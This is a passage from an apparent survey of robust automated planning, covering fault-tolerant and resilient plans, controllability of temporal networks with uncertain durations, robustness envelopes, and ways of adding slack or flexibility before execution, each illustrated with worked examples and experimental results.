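If a planner makes an ordinary plan first and then looks for a recovery from each possible failure, it has to start again with a different plan whenever a failure has no recovery, possibly many times. For *k* = 1, Jensen and colleagues therefore build a main plan and a recovery plan together, working backwards from the goal. The program adds a step to the main plan only if the recovery plan already covers every state that the step's failure could lead to. Otherwise it extends the recovery plan first.

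In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Domshlak (2013) uses an example to show how the plan changes with *k*. A robot has to drive from one place to another, and some road segments may give it a flat tyre. It starts without a spare but can pick one up at each of two places. If nothing can fail, three moves are enough. To survive one flat, the robot also picks up the spare on its route, so the plan takes four actions. To survive two, it has to make a detour for the other spare before entering any risky segment, so the plan takes seven actions when nothing goes wrong. No plan survives three flats, because there are only two spares.

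Limiting the number of failures also makes the problem easier. Deciding whether a plan exists that covers every combination of failures is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. Domshlak proves that with a limit of *k* failures and a single intended effect for each action, the problem is in PSPACE, like ordinary planning. If the covered runs are also reasonably short and *k* is fixed, it is in NP.

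He also shows how an ordinary planning program can solve it by keeping a separate copy of the world for each number of failures. Suppose the robot has a spare tyre and needs to make one move, which may fail and leave it with a flat. The program makes the move in the no-failure copy, which creates a second copy where the move has failed. In the second copy, it changes the tyre, makes the move again and reaches the goal. It then returns to the first copy and confirms the goal there. This single sequence of actions describes a plan with two branches.

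On 30 randomly generated road maps, this translation settled every case with *k* = 1 in under 28 seconds, either by finding a plan or by proving that none existed. A planner built for uncertain outcomes, working on the untranslated problem, settled 8 of the 30 within its ten-minute limit.

### Failures that rule out another try

Limiting the number of failures can give a false sense of security if a failed action changes nothing and the executor may try again. With at most *k* failures in total, at least one of *k* + 1 attempts must succeed, so every ordinary plan would count as robust. The limit is reasonable for a gripper that occasionally slips, but not for one that can't lift heavy balls at all.

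Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues (2023), in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, deal with the second case by forbidding retries. A state is 0-resilient if some plan leads from it to the goal. For larger *k*, it is *k*-resilient if the goal already holds there, or if there is an action *a* such that

- *a* leads to another *k*-resilient state, and
- the original state is still (*k* − 1)-resilient without *a*.

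In their example, a traveller goes from A to G on a map of seven places. D is 2-resilient because the traveller can reach G from there by car, by train or through F. F has only one connection to G, so it is 0-resilient. The route A–B–D–G therefore survives any two failures, while a route through F may not survive one.

The ResPlan program repeatedly runs an ordinary planner to find a plan, checks the plan's states from last to first, and searches for a new plan that avoids any state that is not resilient enough. It was tested on 106 problems from planning competitions and on 30 built for the tests with plenty of spare vehicles and equipment.

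| Failures to survive | Competition problems: plan found | Proved to have no plan | Undecided | Purpose-built problems: plan found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 7 | 43 | 29 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 85 | 29 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 98 | 21 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 97 | 9 |

Most of the competition problems are undecided, although the paper describes them as becoming unsolvable as the number of failures rises. A rival program proved 15 of them impossible for four failures, the most of any program. The table therefore shows more about what the planners can do than about which problems are solvable. The purpose-built problems suggest that redundancy matters a great deal, though they also differ from the competition problems in other ways.

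Forbidding retries is too strict for temporary obstacles, such as a raised drawbridge that will come down in ten minutes. The model also assumes that a failed action leaves the world unchanged, so it can't represent a flat tyre or a dropped box. Jensen and colleagues' model can, but someone has to specify what each failure does.

### Planning without knowing the starting state

Conformant planning looks for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state, with no observations along the way. Suppose a robot is somewhere in a corridor of five cells, doesn't know which one, and stays put if it drives into the end wall. Four moves to the left always bring it to the left end, because each move leaves one fewer cell where it might be.

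Event-proof planning uses the same kind of reasoning about sets of possible states, but the uncertainty comes from events. Chrpa and Karpas (2026) explain that the planner knows the starting state exactly and becomes less certain of the state as the plan proceeds. If somebody in the corridor may push the robot to the right at any time, four moves to the left no longer guarantee where it ends up, and adding more moves doesn't help. A task can also combine events with an uncertain starting state. The definition of an event-proof plan still works if *S*₀ contains several possible starting states.

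Neither kind of plan requires the executor to observe anything, which suits an underwater vehicle with a poor view of its surroundings. Plans for *k* failures do require observation, because a robot has to detect a flat tyre to fit the spare at the right time.

### If no guaranteed plan exists

One objection to all these guarantees is that they are often unattainable. No plan covered every possible series of flat tyres on 29 of Domshlak's 30 road maps, which supports the objection. Chrpa and Karpas made sure that each of their original 18 tasks had a solution, so those tasks are not evidence against it.

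Jensen and colleagues met the same difficulty with a model of Deep Space One, a NASA spacecraft. They could include only two of the original model's four errors, even for *k* = 1, because the electrical system lacked redundancy. No planner can fix that, but the result is useful to an engineer who can still add a spare part. Similarly, a dispatcher who learns that no plan survives a closed bridge might keep a second van on the far bank.

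Limiting the guarantee to *k* failures makes plans easier to find, but the guarantee is of little use if failures are common, as with the plan that used ten unreliable vans. A plan may still succeed after more than *k* failures. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* reports that planning for at most *k* faults, and replanning continually, can give near-optimal results even when more occur.

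Another compromise is to guarantee only the parts of a plan that pass through dangerous states. In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) call a state safe if events alone can't make the goal unreachable from it. Their vehicle uses event-proof plans to travel from one safe state to the next, and it can replan at each. They also describe a way to limit how many unsafe actions occur in a row. The vehicle may still get stuck in a safe state if no event-proof plan leads onward, but events can't destroy it while it waits there.

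Deadlines are harder to handle. If the dispatcher lists "the clock reaches 10:00" as an event, the model allows it to happen before the van has left the depot, so no plan is event-proof. If the model leaves time out, a plan can be resilient and still miss the deadline. Suppose crossing the lifting bridge is the only action that can fail. The ring-road plan is then 1-resilient, because the driver can turn back at 9:15 and go through town, but the van reaches the clinic at 10:10. Rovetta (2025), in a short paper also titled *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, lists resilience with respect to time and resources as future work. To guarantee an arrival time, the dispatcher also needs limits on how long each action can take.

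## Checking whether a schedule survives delays

To guarantee an arrival time, a planner needs a model of how long things take. The usual model is a temporal network, which lists the events in a schedule and the limits on the time between them. Checking a network is easy if the executor controls every duration but takes more care if some are uncertain.

### Events and the limits between them

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl introduced simple temporal networks in 1991. If *tᵢ* and *tⱼ* are the times of two events, every limit in such a network has the form

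*tⱼ* − *tᵢ* ≤ *b*.

A negative *b* sets a minimum gap between the events. For example, *tⱼ* − *tᵢ* ≤ −40 means that event *i* comes at least 40 minutes after event *j*.

Suppose the van can't leave before 9:00, needs at least 40 minutes for the ring road and must arrive by 10:00. If *d* is its departure and *a* its arrival, in minutes after 9:00, then *d* − *a* ≤ −40 and *a* ≤ 60. Adding these gives *d* ≤ 20, so the van has to leave by 9:20. A program can find every implied limit with a shortest-path algorithm, treating events as nodes in a graph and limits as the weights of the edges between them. The limits give each event a window, and any time in that window leaves at least one way to complete the schedule. If the driver leaves at 9:12, the program narrows the arrival window to 9:52–10:00.

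If the clinic wants the box by 9:30, no schedule works. Adding the limits *a* ≤ 30, *d* − *a* ≤ −40 and −*d* ≤ 0 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −10. A network has a solution exactly when no loop of limits adds up to a negative number. Checking for such loops takes time at most proportional to the number of events times the number of limits (Bhargava and Williams, 2019, *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks*). *Maximum Satisfiability of Simple Temporal Problems* (2026) deals with networks with no solution, where the aim is to satisfy as many limits as possible.

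The check is much harder when the plan has either-or limits on timing. In Bhargava and Williams' example of a trip to the beach, lunch must come either half an hour before swimming or immediately afterwards. Deciding whether a network with such limits has a solution is NP-complete.

### Durations that nobody controls

A driver chooses when to leave but not how long the drive takes. A simple temporal network with uncertainty represents each such duration as a range, and the executor learns the actual duration only when the activity ends. A probabilistic simple temporal network uses a probability distribution instead of a range.

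The shortest possible durations matter too, because finishing early can cause problems. Nilsson, Kvarnström and Doherty (2015), in *Efficient Processing of Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, give the example of a dinner that is ready too early and goes cold before everyone can eat. They note that planners often consider only the longest possible durations and assume that finishing sooner does no harm.

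A network is controllable if the executor can meet every limit whatever the uncertain durations turn out to be. There are three versions of this property, which differ in what the executor knows when choosing times:

- Strong controllability means that one set of times, fixed in advance, always works.
- Dynamic controllability means that the executor can always succeed by choosing times as it goes, using only what has happened so far.
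- Weak controllability means that suitable times exist for every combination of durations, but the executor may need to know the durations in advance to choose them.

Suppose the van leaves at 9:00 and arrives sometime between 9:40 and 9:50. A nurse at the clinic has to take ice packs for the vaccine out of the freezer. Three different limits on when the nurse does this give three different results.

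| When the ice packs must come out | Fixed time that always works | Rule that always works without advance notice | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 minutes after the van arrives | 9:50 | At 9:50 | Strong |
| 0 to 5 minutes after the van arrives | None | When the van arrives | Dynamic but not strong |
| 2 to 5 minutes before the van arrives | None | None | Weak only |

If the driver phones five minutes before arriving, the nurse can also meet the last limit. *Agile Controllability of STNUOs* (Eder, 2024) covers such cases by adding "oracles" to the network to represent when information about a duration becomes available.

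A dynamic rule may involve waiting for whichever of two events happens first. Suppose the ice packs can come out up to three minutes before the van arrives or up to five minutes after, but the nurse has to leave for another ward at 9:47. No fixed time works, because the packs must come out by 9:45 if the van arrives at 9:40, and no earlier than 9:47 if it arrives at 9:50. The nurse can always meet these limits by taking the packs out when the van arrives or at 9:47, whichever is earlier.

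Checking strong controllability is as quick as checking an ordinary network. Checking dynamic controllability takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of events. Weak controllability is the least useful of the three, since an executor rarely knows every duration beforehand, and it is also the hardest to check. The problem is coNP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network. Bhargava and Williams also prove that all three checks are in PSPACE for networks with either-or limits and limits that apply only under some conditions, such as a delivery deadline that depends on whether the customer marks the package as urgent. *Recent algorithmic advances in simple temporal networks with uncertainty* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2025) reviews newer algorithms that speed up both checking and execution.

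The guarantee also depends on the executor following the right rules. In *Foundations of Dispatchability for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty* (2024), Hunsberger and Posenato define an algorithm for choosing times during execution. They call a network dispatchable if it is in a form that this algorithm can safely follow, and prove that this holds exactly when every run of the algorithm meets all the limits. *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (2024) warns that some project scheduling methods skip the controllability check and so risk violating a minimum or maximum gap between activities during execution.

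### The price of a guarantee

A guarantee has to cover the worst combination of durations, which can require a lot of slack. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) calculates the smallest allowance that protects every deadline in a factory when added to each job's shortest possible time. For each job, it adds up the differences between the longest and shortest times of the job's tasks. The allowance is the largest of these sums, because with any less, the job with that sum would miss its deadline if all its tasks took as long as possible. The sum covers only a job's own tasks, so time spent queuing for a shared machine would be extra.

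By this rule, a job with ten tasks of five to six minutes each needs a ten-minute allowance. But if the task durations are independent and uniformly distributed over that range, seven minutes would be enough 98.7 percent of the time. A planner who accepts the remaining risk can replace the guarantee with a chance constraint, which requires the schedule to succeed with at least a stated probability.

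*A Decision Diagram Approach for the Parallel Machine Scheduling Problem* (2025) uses chance constraints to assign jobs with random running and setup times to identical machines. The same model can assign operations to operating rooms or home deliveries to vehicles. Kunkler and Rinderle-Ma (2026), in *Planning and Scheduling Business Processes under Control-Flow Uncertainty*, use chance constraints for cases whose activities are uncertain because they depend on decisions made along the way. They estimate the probabilities of these decisions from logs of past cases. One version of their method first chooses the activities to plan, keeping the expected number of unnecessary ones low, and then finds the shortest schedule for them. The other version chooses and schedules the activities at the same time.

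### Two robots at a crossing

Before probabilistic measures became common, schedulers often judged a network by its flexibility, the total slack in its events' time windows. Brooks and colleagues compared flexibility with the chance of success, using two small robots on a T-shaped course. Robot 1 drives from one end of the crossbar to the junction, turns and continues to the foot of the T. Robot 2 must wait until Robot 1 reaches the foot, then drive from the other end of the crossbar to the junction. A straight move takes at least 4.6 seconds and a move with a turn at least 6.6. The robots have 24 seconds in all.

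The network's ten events are each robot's arrival at and departure from each place on its route. Nine have windows of 6.2 seconds and the tenth has one of 17.4 seconds, so the "naive" flexibility, the sum of these windows, is 73.2 seconds. This total counts the same spare time repeatedly. For example, Robot 1's arrival at its starting place and its departure from there each have a 6.2-second window, but the robot must leave one to two seconds after it arrives.

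In 2014, Wilson and colleagues avoided double counting by giving each event a smaller window that doesn't depend on when the other events happen. Measured this way, the flexibility drops to 21.4 seconds. Robot 2's arrival at its starting place accounts for 15.2 of those seconds, which help little because the robot has to wait for Robot 1 anyway.

Even the corrected total doesn't show whether the slack is where the delays are. As with these robots' travel times, a short window where delays are likely can help far more than one twice as long elsewhere. Brooks and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the chance of success directly.

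One simple estimate multiplies the chances that each move fits its window in the original network. It is too optimistic because a slow first move leaves less time for the others. Suppose a van has 30 minutes for two drives, each taking between 10 and 20 minutes, with every duration equally likely. Either drive can take the full 20 minutes if the other takes 10, so each always fits its window and the estimate is 100 percent. But the two together take more than 30 minutes half the time.

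An exact formula would have to account for how earlier moves shrink each window, and such formulas soon become too complex to solve. Brooks and colleagues' formula for the crossing also assumes that the robots choose their own times after learning how long every move will take. Brooks and colleagues therefore used two kinds of simulation instead. One draws random durations, starts each event as early as the limits allow, and counts the successes in 1,000 runs. The other makes a single run in which every move takes its average time given its current window. Before each move, it calculates the chance that the move fits the window, then multiplies these chances together.

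To get realistic distributions, Brooks and colleagues drove three robots around a square 100 times each while a camera tracked them. They then ran the crossing 50 times for each of a range of deadlines, and did the same with a harder course for three robots. On both courses, the simulations followed the robots' actual success rates more closely than flexibility or the simple product did. Flexibility rose almost in a straight line as the deadline got later and had no obvious relation to success.

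The robots succeeded more often than either simulation predicted. Brooks and colleagues' preliminary explanation is that the durations were not independent. A robot that was fast on one leg tended to be fast on the next, which spreads out the total times and so helps only when the deadline is earlier than the average finishing time. But a robot that stopped slightly short of its target arrived sooner and might then need a longer adjustment. This makes errors cancel out, which helps whenever the deadline is later than the average. With 50 runs per deadline, a success rate near 50 percent is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to tell exactly how far the robots outperformed the simulations at any one deadline.

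In a further simulation, Brooks and colleagues made the robots keep to independent windows like those of Wilson and colleagues. At first the program gave some of the uncontrolled moves no slack, which meant certain failure, so the researchers changed it to favor those moves. Even then, the estimated chance of success never exceeded about 16 percent. It fell once the deadline passed 24 seconds, although flexibility kept rising. As the windows got longer, they also moved later, towards travel times that the robots rarely took.

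### Choosing when to start

The random simulation starts every activity as early as possible, which works poorly when two activities have to end together. Lund, Dietrich and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Execution of Probabilistic Temporal Plans*, give the example of two warehouse robots that must reach a packing station within two minutes of each other. Robot A takes six minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes, and Robot B takes two minutes on average, with a standard deviation of one. If both leave at the same time, they succeed 17.2 percent of the time, because B usually arrives too early.

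Lund and colleagues' static method picks start times in advance. It cuts off the least likely durations at both ends of each distribution, leaving a share 1 − α, and checks whether the network with the remaining ranges is strongly controllable. It then searches for the smallest α that passes. If there are *k* independent uncertain durations, the schedule succeeds with a probability of at least

(1 − α)*ᵏ*.

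In the example, the method has B wait 3.98 minutes. Lund and colleagues give this schedule a robustness of 24.6 percent, which is the chance that both journeys stay within their shortened ranges. This is only a guaranteed minimum, because many other runs also succeed, such as those where both robots are slow. With this start time, the gap between the arrivals is roughly normally distributed, with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or 2.24 minutes. The robots therefore arrive within two minutes of each other about 63 percent of the time.

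A dynamic version of the method recalculates the start times as the robots report progress. In one simulated run, A arrived after 3.88 minutes, just before B was due to leave. B left immediately and arrived 1.91 minutes later, in time to succeed. The dynamic version succeeded in 68 percent of runs. In this example, most of the improvement over the paper's figure of 24.6 percent comes from choosing a good fixed start time rather than from recalculating it.

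Lund and colleagues also tested the methods on randomly generated problems with two to four robots, simulating each problem 500 times. The dynamic method had the highest success rates. Starting everything as early as possible came second, ahead of both the static method and an older one based on dynamic controllability. These problems apparently required less waiting than the packing station did, and an executor that starts each step as soon as the last one ends adjusts to delays automatically. The dynamic method took about 26 seconds of computing per simulated run, compared with just under a second for the static method.

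Lund and colleagues were surprised to find that success rates rose as durations became more variable. This may be partly because they made the time windows between robots proportional to the standard deviation, so the problems with the most variable durations also had the widest windows.

### How close a schedule is to a guarantee

A schedule that narrowly fails the test for strong controllability may still be good enough. Akmal, Ammons and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Degrees of Controllability in Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, describe a chemist who starts a reaction that takes 20 to 31 minutes. The chemist must add another chemical within ten minutes of the reaction's end. This starts a second reaction, which takes 30 to 35 minutes, and the chemist must collect the product within ten minutes of its end.

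The experiment is dynamically controllable, because a chemist who stays in the lab can act as soon as each reaction ends. It isn't strongly controllable, because a time fixed in advance for adding the chemical would have to be at least 31 minutes in case the first reaction is slow, and at most 30 minutes in case it is fast. But a chemist who decides beforehand to come in at 30 and 65 minutes fails only if the first reaction takes more than 30 minutes. If all durations in the range are equally likely, this plan works 10 times out of 11, and the chemist may accept that risk to avoid staying in the lab all morning.

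Akmal and colleagues turn this idea into a measure. The ranges of the uncertain durations form a box, with one dimension per duration, that contains every possible combination. The degree of strong controllability is the share of this box taken up by the largest box inside it where a single fixed schedule works for every combination. For the chemist, it is 10/11. If every combination is equally likely, the best fixed schedule succeeds with at least this probability.

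The degree of dynamic controllability is the largest share of the box of possible durations that an executor can handle by reacting to events, and the region handled can have any shape. Suppose two activities run back to back, each takes between zero and two hours, and both must finish within three hours. They succeed whenever their durations add up to three hours or less, which happens in 87.5 percent of the box. The largest box that fits inside this region allows 1.5 hours for each activity and covers only 56.25 percent of the original. It leaves out runs in which one activity is slow but the other is fast enough to make up for it, and this loss tends to grow with the number of durations.

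The exact shape is usually hard to work out, so Akmal and colleagues estimate its share. They find the sets of limits that can't all be guaranteed and treat the sum of the durations involved as normally distributed. For the two activities, this gives 89 percent, close to the true 87.5 percent.

They then compared their estimates with success rates from 50,000 simulated runs per network. The correlation was 0.999 for fixed schedules and 0.952 for schedules that react to events. The estimates for two networks were far too high at first because the executor started some activities too early. When the executor waited longer, the success rates came within 2 percent of the estimates. The simulations drew durations from the same ranges that the estimates assumed, so the results show that the approximations work, but not that real durations follow those ranges.

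Boerkoel, Popowski and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying controllability in temporal networks with uncertainty*, extended the measures to durations with probability distributions. All of these measures count a run as a failure if it breaks even one limit. *On Expected Value Strong Controllability* instead weighs the probability and severity of each violation, which suits a schedule where a late coffee break matters less than a late delivery.

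### Robustness envelopes

A controllability check starts with ranges for the durations and tests whether a schedule can survive them. In *Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans*, Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues (2019) instead start with a finished plan and calculate every combination of durations for which it stays valid. This region is the plan's robustness envelope, and it can also cover other quantities, such as how fast a battery drains.

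Their example is a robot that drives to a site, collects data and drives on to a place where it can transmit them. The first leg takes at least 60 minutes and has to end within 100. The second takes at least 120 and has to end within 200. Driving uses 0.4 percent of the battery per minute, so the robot can drive for at most 250 minutes. If *x* and *y* are the durations of the legs, the envelope is

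60 ≤ *x* ≤ 100, 120 ≤ *y* ≤ 200 and *x* + *y* ≤ 250.

The battery limit links the two durations, because a slow first leg leaves less charge for the second. The same method can find the fastest drain rate at which the plan still works. If the plan allows up to 80 minutes for the first leg and 150 for the second, that rate is 100/230, or about 0.43 percent per minute.

It is easier for an executor to check each duration separately, so Cashmore and colleagues also look for a box inside the envelope. One box allows 60 to 100 minutes for the first leg and 120 to 150 for the second. It is safe, but it covers only 60 percent of the envelope's area. For example, legs of 65 and 170 minutes are valid but fall outside the box.

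The choice of box also depends on what the planner maximizes. Cashmore and colleagues suggest the sum of the widths, which is 40 + 30 = 70 minutes for this box. But a box that requires the first leg to take exactly 60 minutes and allows 120 to 190 for the second also scores 70, even though it allows no delay on the first leg. Multiplying the widths would avoid this, since the second box would then score zero.

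Calculating the exact envelope is slow. The method writes every way of executing the plan as one large logical formula, then eliminates every variable except the uncertain quantities. The running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. In one of the three test settings, a generator that needs refuelling, the program did not finish any of the six problems with four uncertain durations within 30 minutes.

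### Growing a box inside the envelope

Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans*, avoid this by building a box without calculating the envelope at all. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a box of zero width at the planned values.
2. Pick one quantity and extend its range upwards or downwards by a step. The first step is normally as large as the planned value itself.
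3. Check whether the plan is valid everywhere in the larger box. If so, keep the box; otherwise go back to the previous one.
4. If neither direction works for a quantity, halve its step.
5. Stop when every step is smaller than a chosen precision.

For the robot, the box starts at 60 minutes for the first leg and 120 for the second. Extending the first leg by 60 minutes breaks its 100-minute limit, and shortening it is impossible, so the step drops to 30 minutes, which works and gives an upper end of 90. For the second leg, steps of 120 and 60 minutes are too large, but 30 works and gives an upper end of 150. The next successful step extends the first leg to 97.5 minutes. With a precision of one minute, the algorithm might finish with ranges of 60 to 97.5 minutes and 120 to 151.9 minutes. Choosing the quantities in a different order can produce a different box.

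Step 3 is much easier than calculating the envelope, because the program only has to search for one point in the box where the plan fails. The box can be used at any time, since every version of it is safe. In every run that finished, the box reached over 70 percent of its final total width within 50 steps. On a set of delivery problems, the new algorithm finished 15 within an hour, while the exact method finished three.

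### The box as a signal to replan

Cashmore and colleagues used the box to decide when a robot should replan. The plan is guaranteed to remain valid while every observed duration stays inside the box, so the executor keeps following it. As soon as a duration falls outside, the executor requests a new plan.

Cashmore and colleagues tested this on the delivery problems mentioned earlier, in which simulated robots must fill orders before a deadline. The problems simplify the task in a planning competition for logistics robots. Preparing the base of a product takes six steps with average durations of 120 to 170 seconds and a standard deviation of 70 seconds. If the robots detect soon enough that the first order will be late, they can drop it and begin another. The alternative executors replan when a step's duration differs from its expected value by more than a fixed percentage. The table gives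 the share of 100 problems that each executor completed.

| Uncertain durations | Box | 40 percent tolerance | 50 percent tolerance | 60 percent tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 52.2% | 62.2% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 34.7% | 49.0% | 59.4% |
| 4 | 72.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% | 53.4% |
| 5 | 63.0% | 11.8% | 27.9% | 44.5% |

The box did best in every row. In successful runs, it needed 0.1 to 0.2 new plans on average, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 for the 60 percent tolerance.

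The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the fixed rule was still improving at the largest tolerance that Cashmore and colleagues tried. With five uncertain durations, raising the tolerance from 50 to 60 percent increased the rule's success rate by almost 17 points, leaving it about 18 points below the box. Even 60 percent is fairly narrow for the preparation steps. It equals only 1.0 to 1.5 standard deviations, so ordinary variation would exceed it in roughly 15 to 30 percent of cases. The rule also triggers a new plan when a step finishes very early, which seldom threatens a deadline. A fairer comparison would have used a rule that had a wider tolerance for delays and ignored early finishes.

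The box had a smaller advantage in a second test, where battery use was uncertain. It completed 99.2 percent of the problems, compared with 86.8 percent for the 60 percent tolerance and 82.1 percent for the 50 percent tolerance.

A plan can still work when a duration falls outside the box. The exploring robot's run of 65 and 170 minutes would trigger a new plan even though the old one still works. The executor could avoid some of these false alarms by recalculating the box during execution. If the first leg has taken 65 minutes, the second can take up to 185, but the original box allows only 150. Cashmore and colleagues suggest running the algorithm alongside the executor as future work. The box's guarantee also covers only the quantities that the planner chose to vary, so a box for driving times gives no warning if the battery drains faster than expected.

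## Making a plan more robust before it starts

A dispatcher who finds a plan too fragile can choose a different plan, adjust the current one, or give up fixed plans. Small changes are worth trying first because larger ones need more information and are harder to check. The dispatcher should test the result on deviations that weren't used to design it, because a plan tuned to one set of simulated mornings will look better on those mornings than on new ones.

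### Choosing among several plans

The smallest change to the planning process is to generate several valid plans and keep the most robust one. This requires only extra computing time, and it helps when the candidates really differ, as Percassi and colleagues' traffic signal plans did.

The plan that scores best in simulation will usually have a score higher than its true chance of success. Suppose ten plans each have a 90 percent chance of success, and a dispatcher simulates 100 separate mornings for each. The best of the ten will typically score 94 or 95 percent by luck. Simulating that plan again on new mornings removes this bias.

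A program that searches through thousands of schedules needs a way to score them that is faster than simulation. For the largest problems that Loman and colleagues timed, estimating the success probability of 970 schedules with normal distributions took 0.085 seconds, while simulating each schedule 100 times took 1.5 seconds. But a score that predicts robustness well can be a poor one to maximise. They used search programs to build schedules, maximising each of the three measures that had best predicted finishing by the deadline, then simulated every schedule 10,000 times. Maximising the estimated success probability worked best, and maximising the sum of total slacks worked very badly. Loman and colleagues do not settle why, but the sum counts the same spare minutes once for every job that could use them, so a program can probably raise it without making the schedule more likely to finish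 on time.

Some robot systems also check the chosen plan before acting on it. In *EvoPlan* (2026), the software finds a route for each movement and calculates the margin by which the route meets safety rules, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians. The robot moves only if the margin is not negative. Otherwise, the planner receives a fact such as "route 2 is blocked". The system checks only the routes and assumes that each action has its stated effects. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes another system, GAVEL, which checks candidate plans against a model of the world and repairs them before execution.

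### Putting slack where the variation is

If no candidate is good enough, the planner can keep the same actions and redistribute the spare time. A classical result, Cantelli's inequality, helps to decide how much each activity should get. If an activity's duration has standard deviation σ, the chance that it exceeds its average by *b* minutes or more is at most

σ² / (σ² + *b*²),

whatever the shape of the distribution.

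Suppose a van makes two trips whose durations have standard deviations of 1 and 8 minutes, and the timetable has 50 spare minutes to divide between them.

| How to divide the slack | Steady trip | Variable trip | Upper limit on the chance of any overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 25 min | 25 min | 9.4% |
| In proportion to σ | 5.6 min | 44.4 min | 6.3% |
| In proportion to σ^(2/3) | 10 min | 40 min | 4.8% |

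*A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero, 2026) derives the rule in the last row. The variable trip gets most of the slack, but less than its proportional share, because protecting the steady trip takes fewer minutes. The rule is designed for the worst possible distribution. If the planner knew that both durations were normally distributed, the best split would be about 6 and 44 minutes, which is almost proportional.

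Caserta and colleagues tested this kind of buffer on records from a hospital in Madrid. They made schedules for ten periods in late 2018, with 45 to 227 operations each, using only the durations recorded before each period. They then simulated each schedule with the actual durations. The table gives averages per period.

| Time allowed for each operation | Operations starting late | 95th-percentile delay | Largest delay | Overtime |
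|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its average duration | 7.9 | 626 min | 631 min | 597 min |
| Average plus 30 percent | 1.8 | 101 min | 194 min | 598 min |
| Average plus 50 percent | 1.3 | 182 min | 353 min | 603 min |
| Enough to limit the risk of overrun to 10 percent | 0.2 | 18 min | 25 min | 392 min |
| The same, with a separate risk limit for each operation | 0.1 | 7 min | 22 min | 347 min |

Adding 50 percent to planned operation times produced a larger maximum delay than adding 30 percent. Caserta and colleagues explain that longer blocks are harder to spread evenly across rooms, so some rooms got long sequences of operations, where one overrun delayed all the later ones. Most of the improvement came from basing buffers on variation, and choosing a separate limit for each operation added little.

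The ten-hour delays in the first row probably exaggerate the benefit, because the simulation passes every delay on to the next operation, whereas a hospital would move or cancel some operations. The plans being compared also differ in both the amount and the placement of slack. By Cantelli's inequality, a 10 percent limit requires a buffer of three standard deviations. For an operation whose standard deviation is a fifth of its average duration, that is 60 percent extra, more than either fixed percentage in the table. Better evidence on the effect of placement comes from Caserta and colleagues, who tried fixed percentages of up to 125 on artificial test cases. The best of these guaranteed only that the risk of an overrun on the worst day was at most 41.4 percent. Separate limits lowered this bound to between 18 and 28 percent, depending on how unevenly the variation was spread.

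The order of activities also matters, and changing it may have no drawback. In the schedules based on average durations, each minute of earlier overrun delayed an operation near the start of the day by about 0.2 minutes and the tenth operation by about 0.7. Caserta and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Mak and colleagues that, with a single server and under a mild condition, doing the least variable jobs first is best. Loman and colleagues found that a program generally made more robust schedules when it set the order of jobs and the slack together than when it fixed the order first.

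### Removing needless ordering

Planning programs often put actions in a fixed order that the task doesn't require. For example, the van's driver can check the fuel before or after loading the box. A partially ordered plan keeps only the orderings the task requires, so if one action is delayed, the executor can start another that doesn't depend on it. This doesn't help when every step depends on the one before.

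*Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) distinguishes deordering, which only removes orderings, from reordering, which may also add new ones. In both cases, finding a version of the plan with the fewest orderings is NP-hard. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026), which compares such methods, describes how grouping actions into blocks can remove more orderings. For example, a robot with one gripper that has to move two boxes can't pick up the second until it has put down the first, so treating the four actions separately fixes which box goes first. If the pick-up and put-down of each box form a block, the two blocks can go in either order as long as they don't overlap.

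Lima and colleagues' program, which can reorder or skip actions during execution, drops even the orderings that record which actions enable others. It looks for the sequence most likely to succeed by multiplying the chances that each action's preconditions hold. If one sequence starting with *a* has a 50 percent chance of success and two starting with *b* have 30 percent each, the program chooses *a*. It can't add the two 30 percent chances because both sequences may succeed or fail under the same conditions.

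The researchers tested this on simulated robots that collect and deliver orders, using 30 tasks without deadlines and nine with deadlines. They ran each task ten times with their method and ten times with an executor that followed the ordinary partially ordered plan and replanned after each failure.

| Tasks | Success, choosing the order during execution | Success, replanning only | New plans per successful run |
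|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders, no deadline | 98% | 98% | 0.9 against 1.6 |
| Three orders, no deadline | 94% | 97% | 0.9 against 2.0 |
| With deadlines | 91% | 97% | 0.7 against 2.9 |

The new method needed far fewer new plans but didn't succeed more often. With deadlines, its success rate was six percentage points lower, which Lima and colleagues attribute to the time it spent computing. The number of possible sequences can grow factorially with plan size, although the program took less than ten seconds on every plan in a separate timing test. The difference in success rate is only about five runs out of 90, so it could also be due to chance.

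The experiments give little support for their suggestion that the method would suit tasks where some failures are irreversible and replanning can't help. Missing a deadline was such a failure, and the method did no better there. The experiments do show that the number of orderings removed, or of new plans avoided, is a poor substitute for the success rate when judging the method.

### Adding branches for likely failures

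A branch is an alternative course of action that the planner prepares, with a rule for when to take it. It can help only if the executor notices a deviation from the plan while the alternative is still possible.

Foss and Onder, in *Generating Temporally Contingent Plans*, add branches that depend on the time. In their example, a traveller must start registering at a conference by time 140. The traveller's flight leaves at time 30 and takes 45 to 90 time units. From the airport to the conference, a shuttle takes 30 to 60 time units and costs 20, while a taxi takes 15 to 20 and costs 120.

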